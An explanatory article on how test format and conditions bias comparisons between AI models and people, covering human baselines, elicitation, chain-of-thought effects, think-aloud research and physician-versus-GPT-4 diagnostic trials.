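# Comparing AI models with human experts: how the format and conditions of a test bias the result

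## What a comparison between people and a model measures

Researchers compare AI models with people by scoring both on the same test, or on two versions of it. The people may be doctors, engineers, students or workers hired online, and the test may be anything from picture puzzles to a day of programming. Companies, regulators and newspapers then use the result to say whether a model has reached "human level" in some field.

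A test score depends on the format and conditions of the test as well as on the ability of whoever takes it. Someone who has never seen the answer form, or who has two minutes when others had ten, will usually score below their ability. A model can also lose points because of format or conditions, though for different reasons. Part of any gap between a person's score and a model's may therefore come from how they were tested, and a reader needs some idea of how large that part is before drawing conclusions about ability.

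### Four terms

A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on a test, which researchers use to interpret a model's score. Without one, nobody can tell whether 10% on a new test is strong or poor. *Best Practice* (2026) describes this use of a baseline. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which nine countries and the European Union work on methods of testing AI.

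A human baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each ARC puzzle, the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Most workers had five puzzles, three attempts at each and no time limit per puzzle, for $10 and a possible $1 bonus. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, the average score was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. A program scoring 55% would therefore have beaten the workers' average after one attempt but not after two or three. About a quarter of the workers on that set left incomplete data, so the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how they would have done on the rest. Yet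 for 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten or so people who tried the puzzle solved it.

Each of these figures describes human performance on ARC and could be used in a headline. LeGris and colleagues write that their averages show only how "a paid Internet worker" from that marketplace tends to perform for the pay offered, and are not a universal estimate of human ability. They expect that different pay, more time pressure or a broader population might have changed the averages.

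*Elicitation* is everything a tester does to draw out an ability: instructions, examples, practice, tools, time, pay and the format of the answer. For example, a tester might let a person work through one sample question before an exam, or show a model three solved examples in its prompt. NAAIMES uses the term only for models, and warns that weak elicitation hides abilities a model does not display under default settings. It also warns that the tester can overfit, tuning the set-up so closely to one test that the score overstates what the model does elsewhere.

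A *scaffold* is the set of prompts, programs, tools and answer templates around a model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it a harness, which it describes as code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of the state of the task and processes the answers. For a 2024 ARC entry, one developer used a scaffold that had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs to solve the puzzles, let it correct its own code and submitted the top answers by majority vote. The workers in *H-ARC*, by contrast, had a mouse and three tries. People can also have to work through a scaffold, for instance when a doctor must order tests by typing commands into an interface designed for a model.

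A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. For example, a model asked how many minutes lie between 9:40 and 11:15 might write that it is 20 minutes to ten o'clock, 60 more to eleven and 15 after that, before answering 95. Transformers, the usual kind of model, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but each written step gives them another pass. Forbidding written steps can therefore make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve.

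### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They distinguish *performance*, what a person or animal does on one occasion, from *competence*, what they can do under good conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. When a native English speaker says "I swimmed yesterday", listeners take it as a slip and still assume the speaker knows the verb.

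*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to tests of machines, using the examples of infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. They may not know, or they may have poor control of their hands. Psychologists settled the question with a test that needs no hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the infants stared longer at the floating one, showing that they knew things fall.

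The chimpanzee case had the opposite result. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but they also lack the vocal tract for it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Removing the need for speech made the difference between the species look more real.

Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need care because each side works under limits the other does not have. People see sharply only at the centre of their view, while an image classifier receives every pixel of a file. The classifier can answer only from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say anything. If such limits explain why two systems behave differently, the difference is weak evidence of what either can do. Firestone calls a test that allows for these limits "species-fair" and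 describes three ways of building one.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the model human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, and many researchers take this as proof that machines see very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for changes that still fooled them. The changes that worked gave the cat doglike features that people could also see, and people who saw the image only briefly also called it a dog.

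A test can also do the reverse and put the machine's limits on people. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which no human viewer would do unprompted. Zhou and Firestone showed people the pattern and made them choose from a few labels on the machine's own list. People then agreed with the machine more often than chance, so much of the strangeness of the machine's answer had come from the answer format.

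Sometimes a fair test needs different material for people and machines. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Machines' accuracy declined only gradually. However, the patches had been chosen using experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing the machine instead, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

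There is an obvious worry about all this, which is that a determined defender can always propose one more hidden obstacle. Firestone grants that Nim might yet have learned to sign under some still more accommodating test. The reply is that every obstacle a researcher removes without effect leaves fewer excuses, and Firestone gives a case where a difference survived. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem people needed six examples, and the best network had not got significantly above chance after a million. Sharper eyesight could not explain the result, since the people were ahead, and both sides had the same two answers to choose from. (The networks date from 2018, so the result says nothing about current models.)

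### Errors on either side of the comparison

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes a bias called *anthropofabulation*, which means defining a mental ability by the human case and then exaggerating how well humans do. Buckner takes the pattern from research on apes, in which experimenters tested children on a caregiver's lap, with a member of their own species and familiar objects, but tested chimpanzees with human strangers behind Plexiglas and unfamiliar objects. The experimenters overlooked the mismatch because they assumed that a child's success could not depend on these advantages.

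Buckner finds the same habit in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Intuitively, people count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, but human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Counting this way, Buckner arrives at tens of thousands of examples. That count is generous, since views half a second apart are nearly identical, and Buckner admits that nobody has settled how to count examples. Still, the complaint relies on an estimate of how many examples people need that no one had checked.

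Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, identify two ways of dismissing an ability that a model has. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. The definition leaves out knowledge so that the term can apply to a machine without treating it as a person.

*Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows a lack of the ability in question. To test whether models track English grammar, Hu and Frank asked them which of two sentences was better ("Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied") and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. The models often did better on the probability comparison. Answering a question about grammar is a separate task, and some models failed at it even though they handled the grammar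 correctly. Millière and Rathkopf set such a demand aside only if it lowers the score and is independent of the ability under test. A *handicap* is a condition that lowers one side's score without lowering the ability the test is meant to measure. A form that slows doctors down is a handicap in a test of diagnosis, but it is part of the task in a test of record-keeping.

*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the inference that a model which succeeds by an unhuman route cannot have a general solution. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model with a general procedure for addition would be able to add, whether or not children learn that procedure at school, while a model that had memorised a giant table of sums would not. One might object that human methods are the only yardstick available, since humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language. They answer that the human case is a sensible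 place to begin a search but a poor condition for passing. That is fair, but a high score alone does not show whether a model is using a table or a general procedure. Finding out requires new problems or a look inside the model, and they recommend the latter.

These biases all put the model at a disadvantage. A comparison can just as easily favor the model when the people tested are tired or badly instructed and the model's developers have spent weeks on its prompts.

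### The gap as a sum

A little algebra keeps these effects apart. Let H be the people's score and M the model's score under a stated reference condition, for example each side working in the way it normally works. Let h and m be the shifts that the actual test conditions add to each score, or take away. Then

observed gap = (M + m) − (H + h) = (M − H) + (m − h)

A positive gap means the model is ahead. The first bracket on the right is the gap under the reference condition, and the second is the change in the gap caused by the test's conditions.

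In an invented example, people score 70 on a test when they work in their own way and 60 when they must use an imposed format. The model always uses that format and scores 65. So H = 70, h = −10, M = 65 and m = 0. In the published comparison, the model wins by 5 points, 65 to 60. Under the reference condition, the same people and model would have scored 70 and 65, and the model would have lost by 5.

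A harsh condition doesn't bias the comparison if it lowers both scores equally. If the format had also lowered the model's score by 10 points, the gap would have stayed at −5, because only the difference between m and h matters. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *HumanVQA*, a study of questions about pictures. When the questions went from two answer options to the original sets of up to five, people's scores fell by 16 to 21 points and models' scores by 18 to 26, so much of the change cancelled out. Limits on viewing time, however, affect only people. They scored 81.0% when they had the question in advance and unlimited viewing, and 66.9% when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards. Six of the 20 models beat people in the first case and 13 in the second.

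Identical conditions can shift the scores of people and models by different amounts. Language models do about as well as people on puzzles that show one string of letters changing into another and ask the solver to apply the same change to a new string. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models' scores fell, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. On this reading, the shift from the same puzzle was large for the models (m) and close to zero for people (h).

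The answer depends on which reference condition is chosen. A hospital that will make its doctors use the imposed format may take that format as its reference; H is then 60, h is zero and the model is ahead for that hospital's purposes. The formula rules out measuring under one condition and drawing a conclusion about another. It is limited because scores stop at 100, so a model at 98 can gain at most 2 points from better conditions, and because the effects of extra time and extra tools may not be additive. The values of h and m remain guesses until someone runs the test again under the reference condition.

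### Where the shifts come from

The result of a comparison between people and a model can shift with the instructions, practice, display, tools, time, answer format, pay, choice of people or grading. Several of these affect only the people or only the model.

Practice and pay are the clearest cases. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found that wording about incentives had no effect on them. The models' accuracy also stayed flat over repeated trials, whereas people typically improve with practice or tire. A long session with low pay can therefore lower the human score, H + h, without changing the model's score.

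People and models can get the same instructions and still be tested under different conditions. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave 50 people and a range of models the same instructions for a game, but the people played a graphical version in a live one-hour competition, while the models played in text. For a model, the equivalent of time is the amount of reasoning it may write, and this varied. Some models had to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), others could write up to 500 tokens, and some had an adjustable level of effort. With extended reasoning, models matched or exceeded people at drawing inferences from the evidence, though not at deciding what evidence to gather. Which models beat people at inference therefore depended partly on how much reasoning they were allowed to write.

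Rules meant to give people and models the same tools often handicap the people. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks meant to be easy for people, restricted its human participants to pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, with no calculator, search engine or code, to match the conditions for the models. People got 80.3% right on the 315 candidate tasks. The benchmark's developers then removed every task that fewer than three of the four people had solved, selected further for quality, and reported 90.8% on the remaining 136 tasks. The higher figure supports the claim that the final tasks are easy for people, but it overestimates how well people do on tasks of this kind, because the developers selected tasks partly by whether people had solved them.

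The choice of people can affect the result more than anything else. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises readers to check who the humans were whenever an AI outperforms them, and gives a well-known example from 2023. Ayers and colleagues took 195 exchanges from a medical forum on Reddit and gave ChatGPT the same questions. Independent raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, against 22% of the physicians' answers. The physicians had been replying to strangers online, which is very different from a consultation, so the 22% is a baseline for forum replies.

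Poor grading can undo careful work on the rest of a test. A grader who recognises a model's prose may mark it up or down for that reason alone, so some studies use blind grading, where the judges do not know whether a person or a model did the work. NAAIMES is stricter about scoring than about any earlier step. Evaluators comparing models may fit the prompts to each one when they want to find out what it can do, but they should use the same scoring criteria and graders for all of them.

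## Asking people to write out their reasoning

Some researchers tell both people and models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The same instruction affects the two differently. A model's written steps are part of its computation, so writing them lets it do more computation on the problem before it answers. People do most of their thinking without writing, and writing takes time and attention they could have given to the problem.

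Asking for written reasoning adds m to the model's score and h to the people's, so it biases the comparison by m − h. Computer scientists have measured m many times. Psychologists began measuring something close to h long before language models existed, to find out whether talking through a problem in a laboratory changes how people solve it.

### How much written steps help a model

The early evidence on models comes mostly from mathematics. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between answers with written steps (chain-of-thought) and direct answers. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a short program could solve), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score on all other tasks was 56.8 with written steps and 56.1 without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets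 showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving them. Written steps helped mainly with execution. Models did even better when they wrote the equations and passed them to a solver program.

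Many newer models reason before answering without being asked, and asking them to do so helps less. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 PhD-level science questions, each 25 times per condition. Adding "Think step by step" raised the average scores of models without built-in reasoning by up to 13.5%. Of three models with built-in reasoning, two gained about 3% and one lost 3.3%, and answers took 20 to 80% longer.

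A small gain can also mean that the supposedly direct answers already contained reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer from 29 models. The researchers either asked for only the final answer or forced one by writing the start of it themselves and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. On school mathematics, models wrote long answers a third of the time even when the prompt forbade any working. On competition mathematics, unrequested long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for full chain-of-thought.

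The measured benefit of chain-of-thought depends heavily on whether the direct answers used for comparison are requested or forced. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones. Sample questions can also affect the result. When the researchers showed the models five school-mathematics questions with only the answers, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy on requested answers dropped by an average of 5.67 points. A tester who gives people and models the same five samples to be fair may therefore lower the models' scores.

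Models can score much lower when they are prevented from reasoning in writing. In *Broken Chains* (2026), models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Grok family fell to between 3 and 10% on a set of competition mathematics problems under this condition, though Gemini still got 50%. Cutting the reasoning off partway sometimes lowered a model's score more than preventing it entirely. However, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cites findings that many reasoning tokens add little to accuracy and may only explain an answer the model has already reached.

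A current model told to show its reasoning mostly does what it would have done anyway, while people given the same instruction have to start doing something new. Measured against the model's normal way of working, m is close to zero, and it becomes large and negative only when the tester blocks the reasoning.

### What people can put into words

Psychologists often ask people to *think aloud*, which means saying whatever passes through their minds as they work. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) predict when this will change a person's thinking. In their account, people can directly report only what is in short-term memory, the few items they are attending to at that moment. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate result 7 × 45 = 315, but someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer from long-term memory and has no steps to report.

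Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation:

- **Level 1:** the person voices thoughts that are already in words. This should change nothing.
- **Level 2:** the person translates an image or another wordless thought into words. This may take extra time but should leave the course of the thinking alone.
- **Level 3:** the person has to select, explain or justify, for example by giving a reason for each move in a game. This brings in information that the person would not otherwise have attended to, so it can change both the method and the result.

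The experiments they review mostly fit. Karpf had 40 people think aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart by features such as size and colour, and had 20 others learn in silence. The two groups solved about equally many problems, but the talkers took about 50% more time. Newell and Simon compared seven people who talked while searching for proofs in logic with 64 who had worked silently, and found that both groups tried the same approaches about equally often. A result from Ericsson's sliding-tile puzzle fits less well. His talkers made more moves than silent solvers on the first several problems, which suggests that they planned less. But the silent group also entered its moves differently, so talking may not have been the cause.

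A written trace can fall at any of the three levels. Jotting down "45 × 7 = 315" is Level 1, while filling in a form with boxes for the evidence and justification of each step is Level 3. Many model-style formats are closer to Level 3, because their designers want reasoning that someone else can read and grade.

According to the theory, practice makes a skill automatic, and the intermediate steps of an automatic skill no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person can no longer report them. Ericsson and Simon estimate that the skill also becomes roughly ten times faster. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance therefore has less to write down than a student working through a checklist. If a form requires reasons anyway, the doctor has to construct them. If the theory is right, a reasoning form could change an expert's method more than a beginner's, although the studies in the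 review did not test that.

### Puzzles that people solve worse while talking

Ericsson and Simon expected ordinary thinking aloud not to affect accuracy. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found that it did affect accuracy on *insight problems*, where the obvious approach fails and the solution comes suddenly. In one of them, a dealer is offered a bronze coin stamped "544 B.C." and calls the police. The solver has to realise that nobody could have dated a coin by the birth of Christ before it happened. Analytic problems can be solved step by step. One example is working out which of four suspects committed a crime when only one of their statements is true.

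The first two experiments are the closest to a written trace because they used writing. University students had six minutes for each of six insight problems, and the experimenters interrupted them after two minutes. During the 90-second break, one group wrote down in detail how they had been trying to solve the problem, and another did a crossword. In the first experiment, with 86 students, the writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group solved 45.8%. The writers did worse even though they spent longer thinking about the problem, since they continued to think about it during the break.

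The second experiment, with 123 students, added a group that worked without a break, to test whether the crossword had helped by giving students a rest. That group solved 51.2% of the problems, the crossword group 47.5% and the writers 37.3%. The first two figures did not differ significantly, so the rest had not helped and the writing had done harm. The gap between writers and crossword-solvers was 10.2 points in both experiments.

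Writing down one's strategy is a Level 3 task, so Ericsson and Simon could have accepted these results. Schooler and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments with standard think-aloud instructions, in which students said whatever crossed their minds and the experimenter prompted them after 15 seconds of silence. In the third experiment, with 40 students in the analysis, thinking aloud lowered scores on insight problems and had virtually no effect on analytic problems of similar difficulty. In the fourth, with 80 students, those who thought aloud scored 35 points lower on insight problems and less than 2 points lower on analytic ones.

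Half of the students in the fourth experiment were also told that they might be stuck in one way of seeing the problem and should look for another. Among these students, talking lowered scores by 22 points on insight problems and by 29 on analytic ones. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made students treat ordinary logic puzzles as if they had a trick, and search their memories for something they had missed. If so, the harm from talking depends on how a person approaches a problem as well as on the problem itself. A test that warns people about trick questions and makes them write out their reasoning could then lower their scores on questions that writing alone would not have affected.

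Talkers who solved an insight problem took no longer than silent solvers, and in the first two experiments the average solution took about three of the six minutes allowed, so the time limit does not explain why talkers solved fewer of these problems. If talking simply used up attention, it should also have hurt performance on the equally difficult analytic problems, but it did not. Schooler and colleagues think talking draws people towards the thoughts they can express and away from the wordless search of memory that produces an insight.

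Psychologists call this kind of harm *verbal overshadowing*. In the classic case, people who describe a face they have seen are then worse at recognising it. Lane and Schooler (2004) explain in *Skimming the Surface* that describing a face directs attention to features that are easy to name and away from the relations between them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because, as Schooler (2002) points out in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift*, several studies found no link between the quality of a description and later recognition, and the harm often spreads to things the person did not describe. In a long test, writing out the reasoning for one question might therefore affect answers to the next.

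The 35-point effect on insight problems is probably an overestimate. For the last two experiments, Schooler and colleagues chose the three insight problems that had shown the strongest effect in the first two, which tends to exaggerate it. The groups were small, at about 20 students each, and later researchers have not always found the effect. The 10-point effect from the writing experiments is a better guide, though it applies to students solving puzzles.

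### Thinking aloud and having to explain

The largest summary of this research, *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011), supports Ericsson and Simon on ordinary thinking aloud. It combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found a correlation of −0.03 between thinking aloud and performance, so thinking aloud accounted for about a tenth of one percent of the variation in scores. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts scored higher than people who worked in silence.

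Thinking aloud can help on some tasks and hurt performance on others even if its average effect is near zero. In *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) tested 30 younger and 31 older adults on several tasks, including a short form of Raven's Matrices, in which the solver picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. Thinking aloud raised the older adults' scores on the matrices and had no effect on the other tasks.

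Explaining helps most clearly on problems where planning helps. Gagné and Smith, whose experiment Ericsson and Simon review, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Some people had to state a reason for every move while they practised with two to five discs. When everyone went on to six discs, those people needed fewer moves and less time than the others. Wilder and Harvey repeated the practice stage and found the same reduction in moves among people who gave their reasons silently. The gain seems to come from having to find a reason, and asking for written reasons is only one way to make people do that.

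Research on *self-explanation* in education has also found that students who explain a text or a worked example to themselves generally learn more than students who only read it. But these studies usually measure what students have learned afterwards, while a benchmark measures what someone can do at the time of the test. Schooler and colleagues add that the studies in which talking improved problem-solving all used step-by-step problems with few options at each step.

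Asking people to write out their reasoning can therefore lower their scores, raise them or leave them unchanged. It is likely to lower scores when the answer depends on recognition or on suddenly seeing the problem differently, and likely to raise them when people would otherwise rush into a problem that needs planning. On routine step-by-step work, it may only take extra time. Most professional tasks mix all of these, so nobody can correct an old comparison by adding a fixed number of points to the human score.

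People also react differently to thinking aloud. In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) asked 44 people how thinking aloud had affected them during a 30-minute online research task. Ten called it unfamiliar or unnatural, eight said it divided their attention, and seven said it took extra time. Five said it helped them focus, and five said it helped them remember what they read. The study had no silent group for comparison, so these impressions may not match any change in results.

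### What writing costs in time

If a 30-minute test requires people to write out 600 words of reasoning, someone who types 40 words a minute will spend half the test typing. A model writes 600 words in seconds, and most benchmarks do not time it.

The true cost depends on how much thinking the person can do while typing. If half of the typing time doubles as thinking time, the loss is 7.5 minutes. More generally, for W words at a speed of s words a minute, with a share c of the typing time also serving as thinking time,

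time lost = (1 − c) × W ÷ s

The usability research company MeasuringU tested the effect of thinking aloud in ten experiments, described in *Does Thinking Aloud Affect Task Metrics?* In these, 423 people each attempted one task on a travel, property or restaurant website, and were randomly assigned to think aloud or work silently. According to MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, those who thought aloud took about 20% longer, but in most of the experiments they completed the task about as often. At that rate, someone thinking aloud for 30 minutes gets as much done as in 25 minutes of silent work. With the 50% increase that Karpf measured, the equivalent is 20 minutes. Typing is slower than speaking, so writing out all of one's reasoning could easily add more time than either figure.

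Time spent writing lowers a score only if time is short. Suppose a person has 30 minutes for ten questions that each need three minutes of thought, and the form requires 60 words on each. If the person cannot think and type at once, each question takes four and a half minutes, and time runs out during the seventh. Someone who gets 80% of finished questions right would expect to score 8 out of 10 without the form and about 5 with it. With an hour for the same test, the person could finish every question even with the form, and h would depend only on how writing affected the person's thinking.

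### Tasks on which reasoning hurts people and models

Writing out their reasoning would not bias a comparison between people and models if it hurt both equally. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which reasoning makes both do worse. They began with six types of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words or deliberate. They judged that the human limit behind the failure would also apply to models in three of the six, and predicted that chain-of-thought would lower models' scores on those three but not on the others.

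The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They tested only models, so the human findings come from the older studies.

| Task | People do worse when they | GPT-4o, direct answer → chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar | try to put the rules into words | 87.5% → 64.4% |
| Pick out a face seen before | describe the face | 64.0% → 51.2% |
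| Learn labels for vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | explain the labels | 2.9 → 12.5 rounds to learn them all |
| Spot that two statements contradict each other | first explain how both could be true | 53.2% → 93.9% |
| Judge water levels in tilted glasses | reason in words instead of imagining the tilt | 38% → 40% (not significant) |
| Choose the best of four apartments from many facts | deliberate over the choice | 80% → 87% when one was clearly best; 47% → 45% when it was close |

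The first three predictions held for most of the models. The vehicle task shows how chain-of-thought can lower accuracy. One feature of each vehicle predicted its label 80% of the time, while its unique colour identified it exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually labelled every vehicle correctly by the second or third round. With chain-of-thought, it kept returning to the 80% rule and continued to get about eight vehicles in ten right, even though its prompt still contained all the correct answers from earlier rounds. People who have to explain the labels make a similar mistake by looking for a simple rule where there is none.

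One exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about the same on the letter strings with or without written reasoning. The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, comes from comparing the reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o answering directly. Because these are different models, the drop may have causes other than the reasoning.

On the other three tasks, the models did not follow the human pattern, for a different reason each time. Most models were close to guessing on the contradictions when they answered directly, so their scores could not fall much further. People do better on the tilted glasses when they imagine the movement, but models have no experience of movement. In the apartment study, people saw 48 statements for one second each and had to choose from memory, while the models could refer to every statement, and reasoning helped them add up the good and bad points.

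Liu and colleagues admit that their changes to the tasks are another possible explanation. For example, people had drawn the water level on a picture of a glass, while the models chose between four marks. Writing out their reasoning might have hurt the models too on the original version. The models also date from 2024, so their scores are out of date.

The apartment task is more troubling for a comparison between people and models than the letter strings are. Suppose a test like it asks both sides to write out their deliberations, which lowers the people's score by 5 points and raises the model's by 7. The gap then moves 12 points in the model's favour, although neither side's ability has changed. On the letter strings, writing out the reasoning lowers both scores, so part of the effect cancels out. How much cancels is unknown, because the human studies and the model tests used different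 materials and scales.

### No direct test with experts

The direct way to measure h would be to give experts the same benchmark questions and randomly assign them either to fill in a model-style reasoning form or to answer freely. No published study appears to have done this. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from students and volunteers solving puzzles, many of whom were speaking rather than writing. It gives good reason to suspect that filling in a written reasoning form affects the scores of experts such as doctors, but it can't be used to estimate the effect in points.

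Two recent studies came close to measuring how the answer format affects people's results. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gave people the same scoring rubric and worked examples as the models. It also randomised which problems each person saw and whether they solved problems before or after grading other solutions, but it did not vary the answer format. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) gave 100 people and two models the same 20 problems about using everyday objects as makeshift tools, such as getting a hot cake out of an oven. A chain-of-thought version of the models' prompt included an instruction to evaluate each object separately, but the main analysis compared people with models, not people working in two formats. Either study could have measured the effect of the format by giving half of its participants a different answer form.

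## Doctors scored on a written reasoning form

Several well-known comparisons between doctors and language models have scored both on a written reasoning form. The method goes back to a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Physicians scored 74% with their usual reference sources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4, then a leading model. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

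The trial took place in late 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. The trial still matters because later studies reused its cases, its form and even its doctors' scores.

### The form and its points

The 50 physicians were 26 attendings, who had finished their training, and 24 residents, who were still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases, each giving the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

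For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), who reused the form in *From Tool to Teammate*, give a total of 19 points, which divide as follows:

| Part of the form | Points |
|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses, 1 point each if plausible | 3 |
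| Findings that support each diagnosis, up to 2 points each | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis, up to 2 points each | 6 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

The findings for and against carry nearly two-thirds of the points, and the final diagnosis carries about a tenth. Graders gave no points for an implausible diagnosis, but they did not mark down sound reasoning about it. A physician who filled in every box well but chose the wrong final diagnosis could score 17 out of 19, or 89%. One who got the diagnosis and the next steps right but left the "against" boxes empty could score at most 13, or 68%.

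Goh and colleagues chose this weighting because they considered diagnostic accuracy too shallow a measure and wanted to score the reasoning behind each diagnosis. They adapted the form from *structured reflection*, an exercise that medical teachers use to make doctors reconsider a first impression. Doctors have to give reasons when they fill in the form, which makes it Level 3 verbalisation in Ericsson and Simon's terms. It might have improved some doctors' diagnoses as well as slowing them down.

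### Grading and prompting in the first trial

Three experienced physicians used 65 pilot answers to refine the scoring. In the trial, two of them graded each case independently and discussed any scores that differed by more than 10%. The graders did not know which group a participant was in, and GPT-4's answers were mixed in with the rest. But nobody reworded GPT-4's answers, so a grader might have recognised its prose.

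The research team developed GPT-4's prompt over several rounds, following published advice on prompting, and included no solved examples. A researcher entered the prompt with each case and its questions, and repeated this three times in separate sessions. The physicians who could use GPT-4 had no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 participants had used such a chatbot once or never.

Physicians with their usual resources took a median of 565 seconds per case to read it, look things up and write up to 13 entries. That is about 43 seconds per entry for a physician who wrote all 13. The time limit was less harsh than this pace suggests, because the instructions put quality before finishing and the main analysis left out incomplete cases. The typical physician completed five of the six cases.

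GPT-4 alone beat the physicians with usual resources by 16 points in the statistical analysis, but with only three runs of the model, the 95% confidence interval was 2 to 30. A year later, Everett and colleagues gave the same cases and form to 70 other physicians, with different graders. Those who first answered without AI averaged 75%, and a customised GPT-4 alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on how its scores are summarised. The human baseline therefore seems stable for doctors like these, who were mostly internists at American teaching hospitals. But because both studies used the same form, we can't tell from them how much the form itself lowered the doctors' scores.

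### Management decisions

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, applied a similar method to *management*, which covers decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up. They gave five cases in stages to 92 physicians, who could not change an earlier answer once new information arrived. Physicians with usual resources averaged 35.7%, and those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, but its lead over the physicians with usual resources could have been due to chance.

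The scores are low because of the *rubric*, a list of points for which a grader gives or withholds credit. A panel of five people, most of them outside experts, wrote one for each case. They made it as thorough as possible and allowed points for every answer they considered reasonable. One case, about a 72-year-old who develops an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, was worth 23 points. A strong sample answer earned 21 and a weak one 8. Goh and colleagues warn that a higher score reflects a more comprehensive answer and that no cut-off marks good care, so 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

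Graders also took nothing off for wrong answers, so someone who wrote four good ideas and two bad ones could score as well as someone who wrote only the four good ones. The rubric did cap the points for each question, which limited the benefit of very long lists.

The preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) conceded that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better "merely through verbosity alone". The researchers checked this for the published version and found that longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. Adjusting for length cut the benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

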